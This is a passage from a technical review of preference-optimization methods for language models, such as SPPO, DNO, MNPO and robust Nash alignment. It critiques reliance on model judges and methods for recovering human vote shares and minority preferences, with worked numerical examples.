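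SPPO's main comparison comes closer to the full control because its evaluator, GPT-4, neither rated nor wrote the training answers. However, some of the labels used to train PairRM, the judge that rated those answers, may have come from GPT-4.

None of these comparisons measures what people would prefer. Tsai and colleagues ran no human study, and the main evaluations of SPPO, S-SPPO and the original DNO also relied on model judges and questions with known answers. Li and colleagues collected human votes for their work on preference leakage. Those votes are a useful check on judges, but they don't cover policies trained with SPPO or DNO over several rounds.

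### Do the trained policies still give varied answers?

If a judge always prefers the answer that one group of raters favors, the game's equilibrium gives that group's answer every time. Researchers could test whether training has this effect by sampling many answers to each prompt before and after training and comparing how much the answers vary. The reported results for SPPO, S-SPPO and DNO mostly cover win rates, scores and length, and Tsai and colleagues say they didn't measure the diversity of their samples.

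Some published figures offer indirect evidence that the third SPPO policy did not always give the same answer to a prompt. Using PairRM to choose among 16 answers still improved the policy's results, which would have been impossible if all 16 were the same. The gain was 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the original model, but it didn't shrink steadily from round to round.

In DNO's UltraFeedback experiment, the second batch produced 62,900 new training pairs in which one of the policy's own answers beat another, but the third produced only 10,900. The answers may have become more alike, or GPT-4-Turbo may have given nearly all of them high marks, since their average score was 5.25 out of 6. Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run had no comparable drop, with about 19,000, 25,000 and 18,000 such pairs in successive rounds.

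Differences in quality are a poor measure of variety of opinion. Two answers that recommend opposite actions can both score 5, so a policy that used to give both might now give only one without any change in its average score.

Chen and colleagues claim that S-SPPO preserves variety because its penalty keeps the policy's internal representations of different answers apart. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but two representations can differ while the texts express the same view. They compare win rates with and without the penalty, which doesn't test the claim.

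The usual benchmarks would probably miss a loss of variety. Tsai and colleagues took one answer per prompt and set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, almost to zero. Suppose a policy starts its answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent. At that temperature it would nearly always start with "Yes", so it would score the same as a policy that never starts with "No".

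### Cycles and the equilibrium

Tsai and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test how DNO handles intransitive preferences. AlpacaEval alone can't test this, because it compares every policy with the same fixed opponent and ranks them by a single win rate. A cycle among three policies could appear only if a judge compared them with one another.

When Wu and colleagues compared the policies with PairRM as the judge, it preferred the third IPO policy to the third SPPO policy. SPPO's final policy was therefore not an equilibrium of the unregularised game that PairRM defines. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which covers the average of many exactly computed rounds. But it means SPPO's advantage under GPT-4-Turbo can't be due to reaching PairRM's equilibrium, and stopping short of it may even have helped.

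## Attempts to put several raters back

Some researchers have replaced the single judge with several judges or with models prompted to act as different people. Others have changed the game or tried to represent separate groups of human raters. Extra sources of preference restore disagreement among raters only if they differ from one another as people do. They can also serve the more modest purpose of limiting the damage when one judge is wrong.

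### Panels of judges

A developer can combine several judges' verdicts by majority vote or by averaging. If three judges give answer y probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of beating y′, a vote records a win for y because two of them favour it. The average is 0.57, which shows that the panel is divided.

Taking a majority vote among judges discards the size of the majority, even if the judges vary exactly as people do. If 60 per cent of raters prefer y, and each judge independently prefers y with the same probability, the fraction of judges that prefer y is an unbiased estimate of the share of raters who do. But a majority of 25 such judges will prefer y about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time, approaching 100 per cent as the panel grows.

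Averaging has its own weakness if each judge scores one answer at a time. Each answer then gets a single average score, so the panel's preferences can't form a cycle, although majority votes by the same judges on each pair could.

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's probability differs from the true vote share by an error, that all the errors vary equally, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation c. Averaging n judges then reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

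n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The correlations in the table are assumptions, not measurements:

| Correlation between errors | Panel of 3 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, any number of them gives no more information than two independent judges would. Correlation also makes majority votes less accurate. Three independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict 78 per cent of the time. If all three share a single verdict on half of the pairs and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time.

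Averaging also reduces a bias that only some of the judges have. If one of three judges adds 0.4 to the log-odds of text in its own style, averaging the three judges' log-odds cuts the bonus to 0.13. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all three share.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, warn that combining judges risks correlated mistakes, but they don't measure the correlation among their own judges.

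However, judges from different model families sometimes disagree. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had three models compare two policies' summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. In one comparison, a DeepSeek model preferred the first policy's summary 70.8 per cent of the time and a Nemotron model 49.2 per cent. If the two models saw the same summaries, as the printed examples suggest, they disagreed on at least 21.6 per cent of the posts.

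In one example post, a man asks whether women like romantic gestures. Nemotron chose the shorter summary for its conciseness, while a Gemma model chose the longer one because it explained why the man was asking. People might well disagree about this too, but without human votes, nobody can tell whether the panel disagrees on the same posts as people do, or in the same proportions.

### Simulated raters

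A developer can also prompt models to rate answers as different kinds of people would. Sprejer and colleagues wrote prompts for 14 personas, including a child, a student, a professor and a chief executive. They tried to predict the personas' scores from the scores of ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity.

The data were 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback. For each answer, the researchers picked one persona at random and used its score as the target. They compared predictors by R², the fraction of the variation in the target scores that a predictor explains:

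| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of ten fitted curves, one per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Combining judges clearly helped, but each judge in this experiment considered only one quality, so the result doesn't show that ten such judges predict preferences better than one judge with a general prompt. Linear regression alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over the plain average, so much of the gain may come from putting the scores on the right scale.

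When Sprejer and colleagues replaced the random persona's score with the average of all 14, the R² of their fitted curves rose from 0.575 to 0.695. They attribute the difference to conflict between the personas, which averaging removes from the target. If the predictor were equally good in both tests, the answers' average scores would account for roughly 83 per cent of the variation (0.575/0.695). The other 17 per cent would come from differences between personas and random variation in their scores.

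The personas were supposed to be highly diverse, so 17 per cent seems low. Human ratings of the same answers would show whether it is too low, but Sprejer and colleagues had none. They acknowledge that using models to simulate the people whom other models must predict is partly circular.

Sprejer and colleagues' method would also lose the variety in a more realistic set of personas. It minimises squared error, so it learns the average score, which hides disagreement. A developer could instead count how many personas prefer each answer, but the result would depend on which personas were included. Sprejer and colleagues give all 14 equal weight, which they call a strong assumption. Each persona also represents a type of person, such as a student or a professor, with a single prompt, and the experiment doesn't test whether its ratings vary as much as those of real students or professors.

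A further test distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them harsher or more generous. The plain average lost up to 40 per cent of its R², while the trained predictors were much more stable. But these distortions kept each judge's ranking of the answers, so no judge's verdict on any pair would have changed. The test doesn't cover length bias or self-preference, which do change such verdicts.

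### More players, one judge

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) presents competition against a whole population as a way to capture diverse preferences. In the main version by Wu, Huang and colleagues, though, the population consists of opponent policies that share one judge. Player i's next policy is

πᵢ(y | x) ∝ [ ∏ πⱼ(y | x) ]^(1/(n−1)) · exp( η/(n−1) · Σ P(y ≻ πⱼ | x) )

where the product and the sum run over the other n − 1 players. The first factor is the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities for y. The second raises the probability of answers that beat those opponents on average.

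The formula contains only one preference function, P. If raters split 55 to 45 between two answers and the judge gives the first a 95 per cent chance of winning, adding opponents won't correct that estimate. Adding them changes which answers the judge compares, but the judge still applies the same preferences.

Wu, Huang and colleagues use earlier versions of the policy as opponents to make training steadier. By their count, SPPO and DNO are two-player games, while INPO, a related method, has three players because it uses both the current policy and the original model as opponents. The third player is therefore a saved copy of a language model, not another rater.

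The heterogeneous version from Wu, Huang and colleagues comes closer to having several raters. It trains several policies at once, each with its own reward model. They simulated differing annotators with three existing reward models (ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM) rather than using a group of people.

Suppose this version has two players, and one's reward model favours y as strongly as the other's favours y′. The loss pushes each policy's log-odds of answering y towards λ times the other policy's log-odds, plus g for the first policy or minus g for the second, where λ is the weight on the opponent and g is the target gap in reward. With λ = 0.5 and g = 2, the first policy settles at answering y 79 per cent of the time and the second at 21 per cent. With λ = 1, if both policies start at an even split and update simultaneously, they never settle. They move apart in one round and return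 to an even split in the next.

These percentages depend on λ and g, and would be the same whether the first reward model represented 90 per cent of people or 10 per cent. The developer also ends up with two policies and still has to decide which to use, or how often to use each.

Wu, Huang and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B and trained for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates:

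| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO with earlier policies and ArmoRM | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, ArmoRM's policy | 57.6% | 50.9% | 7.52 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, Skywork's policy | 56.0% | 50.3% | 7.40 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO, Athene's policy | 59.6% | 51.2% | 7.07 |

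The cleanest comparison is between the two rows with ArmoRM. Adding the other two players and their reward models raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.3, both less than the sampling error. The MT-Bench score rose by about half a point. Wu, Huang and colleagues claim better alignment "under heterogeneous annotator conditions", but scores from a single evaluator can't show whether people with different preferences are each more satisfied.

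### Preparing for the judge to be wrong

Ahmed and colleagues keep one judge but don't assume that its probabilities are right. They consider every preference function within a certain distance of the judge's and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. If p̂ is the judge's probability for a pair and p is an alternative, the set contains all alternatives for which

Σ [ p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)) ] ≤ ρ

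The sum covers all pairs of answers to a prompt, so ρ is a shared budget, and a large change on one pair leaves less for the others. Changing a confident verdict uses much more of the budget than changing a narrow one:

| Judge's probability | Budget needed to lower it to 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0.087 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |

Leaving out the usual penalties for moving away from the starting model, the robust policy solves

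max_π min_π′ min_p P_p(π ≻ π′)

where P_p is the win rate under the alternative preferences p. An adversary chooses both the opponent π′ and the preferences p. This makes the solution a worst-case optimum and not, in general, a Nash equilibrium of the judge's game. Its guaranteed win rate can be below one half.

For example, suppose there are two answers, the judge gives y a 55 per cent chance of being preferred, and ρ is 0.02. The adversary can then choose any probability from about 45 to 65 per cent, so it can reverse the majority. Without penalties, the best policy answers y 75 per cent of the time, because its worst win rate is about 46 per cent at both ends of the range. The ordinary equilibrium would answer y every time.

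This apparent protection for the minority depends on doubt about which answer has the majority. If the judge gives y a 70 per cent chance and the budget is still 0.02, the adversary can't bring the probability down to 50 per cent. The robust policy then always answers y, even if 30 per cent of people prefer y′.

The guarantee also holds only if the true vote shares lie inside the set. If the true share is 55 per cent and an overconfident judge predicts 95 per cent, the budget ρ must be at least 0.69 for the set to include the true share. Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting ρ from the amount of comparison data or from the variation between annotator groups. A budget based only on the amount of data would not account for a bias shared by all the labels.

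The worst case is hard to compute because the opponent's best policy depends on the preferences and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues replace the problem with a four-player game: the policy, its opponent, the alternative preference function, and a multiplier that penalizes the adversary for exceeding the budget. They prove that the average policy over many rounds approaches the robust optimum, up to an error term. Under their main assumptions, this term is at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. In their first experiment, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, so the term is at least 1, while a win rate only ranges from 0 to 1. A stronger assumption removes the term. They state that their experiments don't verify the guarantees.

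That first experiment used 60 artificial games with three answers each. Every game had a cycle with two large majorities and one slim one. Suppose A beats B with 53 per cent of the vote, B beats C with 80 per cent, and C beats A with 80 per cent. The equilibrium policy picks A and B 47.6 per cent of the time each and C 4.8 per cent. If A's share against B falls to 47 per cent, B beats both rivals and the equilibrium policy always picks B. The old policy would still win 47 per cent of comparisons against B. A small error in the vote shares can therefore change the equilibrium completely even though the old policy still performs nearly as well.

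With ρ = 0.2, robust training improved the worst-case payoff in all 60 games, by 0.031 on average, and closed 96 per cent of the gap to the best possible policy. Training with ρ = 0.4 was too cautious when the adversary's budget was only 0.05, and the resulting policies never did better than the ordinary equilibrium at that budget.

In the second experiment, the policies chose among eight continuations of each of 8,000 film reviews. The three "annotator groups" were scoring rules that favoured detailed, concise or balanced text. Both the robust and the ordinary method received the exact average of the groups' preferences, which real training would have to estimate. When Ahmed and colleagues then changed the groups' weights, the robust policy won at least half the time against the ordinary one in 78 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the training budget and the size of the change.

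This count treats an exact tie or a win rate of 50.1 per cent the same as a much higher win rate. Ties may be common, since both policies can converge on the same continuation. No policy can beat an exact equilibrium under the preferences that define it, unless penalties have constrained that equilibrium. The high pass rates after small changes are therefore probably due in part to ties or penalties, and they don't measure how well either policy served each group.

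In the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the judge. They gave PairRM each pair of summaries in both orders and used people's comparisons of summaries to fit one number that scales its confidence. PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in 1.4 per cent of 1,000 sets of three summaries, and the best-fitting scores differed from its probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points. On these summaries, at least, PairRM's general form made little difference to which answer won.

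PairRM's log-odds for these summaries averaged about 3 in absolute value, which corresponds to a probability of 95 per cent. The larger of the two training budgets averaged 0.05 per comparison, enough to lower that probability to about 87 per cent. Training therefore prepared the policy for a slightly less confident PairRM, but not for one that was confident about pairs on which raters were evenly divided.

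The DeepSeek, Gemma and Nemotron judges compared the robust policies with an ordinary policy trained by a version of Nash-MD. The robust policy won between 58 and 73 per cent of the time in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. When a Bradley-Terry reward model replaced PairRM in training, the robust policy won more than half the time in ten of twelve comparisons, though two of those were close to even. It clearly lost one of the other two.

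This is useful evidence that the gains aren't specific to PairRM. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty set, because the robust method also replaces Nash-MD's opponent with a separately trained policy. Ahmed and colleagues use the three judges to simulate users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, but no humans judged the results.

### Algorithms for groups of human raters

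Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a retitled version of their paper on population-proportional learning, give an algorithm for the objection that the equilibrium is not proportional. It relies on each answer's lowest vote share against any rival, uᵢ, which is an upper limit on its share of first choices. The policy gives answer i the probability

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ

With two answers, this equals the vote share, so a 51 to 49 split gives a policy that picks them with probabilities of 51% and 49%. With more answers, it can only approximate the shares of first choices. If half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, each uᵢ is 0.5 and each answer gets a third of the probability. Matching the shares of first choices would give A and C half each and B nothing.

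Kim and colleagues prove that each answer gets at least 1/Σuⱼ of its proportional share, a guarantee that a developer can calculate from the vote shares alone. In their test with 20 films, the average uᵢ was 0.189, so the guarantee was about 26 per cent, below the 49 per cent the policy achieved. No method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share for every population, where M is the number of answers, so the limit for 20 films is 10 per cent.

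A second formula lets the developer favour majorities. It multiplies each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ), then divides each product by the sum of the products. On a 55 to 45 split, β = 0 gives the majority's answer 55 per cent of the time, and β = 10 gives it 77 per cent. As β grows, the policy increasingly favours an answer that beats every other.

The film test used real people's rankings but no language model. To apply the method to one, Kim and colleagues train a model to estimate the uᵢ values and then train a policy on those estimates. They did this with Qwen2.5-3B in three tests and compared the results with DPO. In the table, the share is the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-served group received, and the win rate is against the original model:

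| Test | Share, β = 0 | Share, DPO | Win rate, β = 0 | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 8.8% | 0.0% | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| Level of expertise | 14.3% | 13.2% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| Style | 50.1% | 37.9% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The colour test used 1,000 artificial raters with random tastes. In the style and expertise tests, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the policies' answers by group. The method improved representation substantially for colours and style but hardly at all for expertise. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications and describe the results as initial evidence.

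Their method relies on accurate vote shares. If a judge predicts 95 per cent support for an answer that actually has 55 per cent, the other answer's uᵢ falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and so does its probability in a choice between the two. If the judge only picks a winner, an answer that loses even one comparison gets a probability of zero. A proportional rule therefore can't recover minority preferences that the judge's output leaves out.

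Other researchers try to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Suppose 90 per cent of people want y, the other 10 per cent want y′, and each group's satisfaction is the chance of getting its preferred answer. The best policy by this standard gives each answer half the time. This protects the small group but deliberately ignores vote shares, so the policy would be the same if the groups were equal in size. According to Kim and colleagues, such methods generally require the developer to know each rater's group.

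Chidambaram and colleagues avoid such labels by inferring the types and training a policy for each, but opposed types were hard to recover in their simulation. A developer who did recover them would also learn the size of each type, and could calculate the population's vote shares by weighting each type's preferences by its size. Separate policies would also let users choose between them.

### Vote shares or spread risk?

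These methods differ in the human data they need, in what they cost, and in whether they could recover the vote shares of real people:

| Method | Human data it needs | Main extra cost | Does it recover human vote shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | None to run, but votes to check it | One query per judge for each pair | Only if the judges vary as people do |
| Persona-based aggregator | None in the published test | Ten judge scores per answer, plus persona scores for training | No, it predicts an average score |
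| MNPO with earlier policies | Whatever trained its one judge | Comparing the policy with several saved ones | No more than its judge does |
| Heterogeneous MNPO | Whatever trained its reward models | One policy per reward model | No, it has no group sizes |
| Robust Nash Alignment | Enough to choose a realistic budget | A second policy and a model of the adversary | No, it limits losses if the shares are near the judge's |
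| Proportional learning | Accurate vote shares | About the same as reward-based training, and more than DPO | No, it takes them as input |
| Separate rater types | Group labels, repeated choices or choices among three answers | One policy per type | Yes, if the types and their sizes are right |

Most of the methods spread risk across models or possible errors, which can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help minorities. Recovering vote shares requires collecting votes from people. With n randomly chosen raters per pair, the standard error of a vote share is at most 50/√n percentage points, or 5 points with 100 raters. Distinguishing a 55 to 45 split from an even one with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 400 raters. At that rate, the 200,000 pairs in one SPPO round would require almost 80 million human judgements.

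A cheaper option is to collect many votes on a small sample of pairs and use them to correct the judge. Ahmed and colleagues' adjustment of PairRM is a simple example of correction with human data. Scaling the judge's confidence by a single number, though, applies the same adjustment to every pair. This can make an overconfident judge more cautious on average, but it can't identify the pairs on which people disagree.
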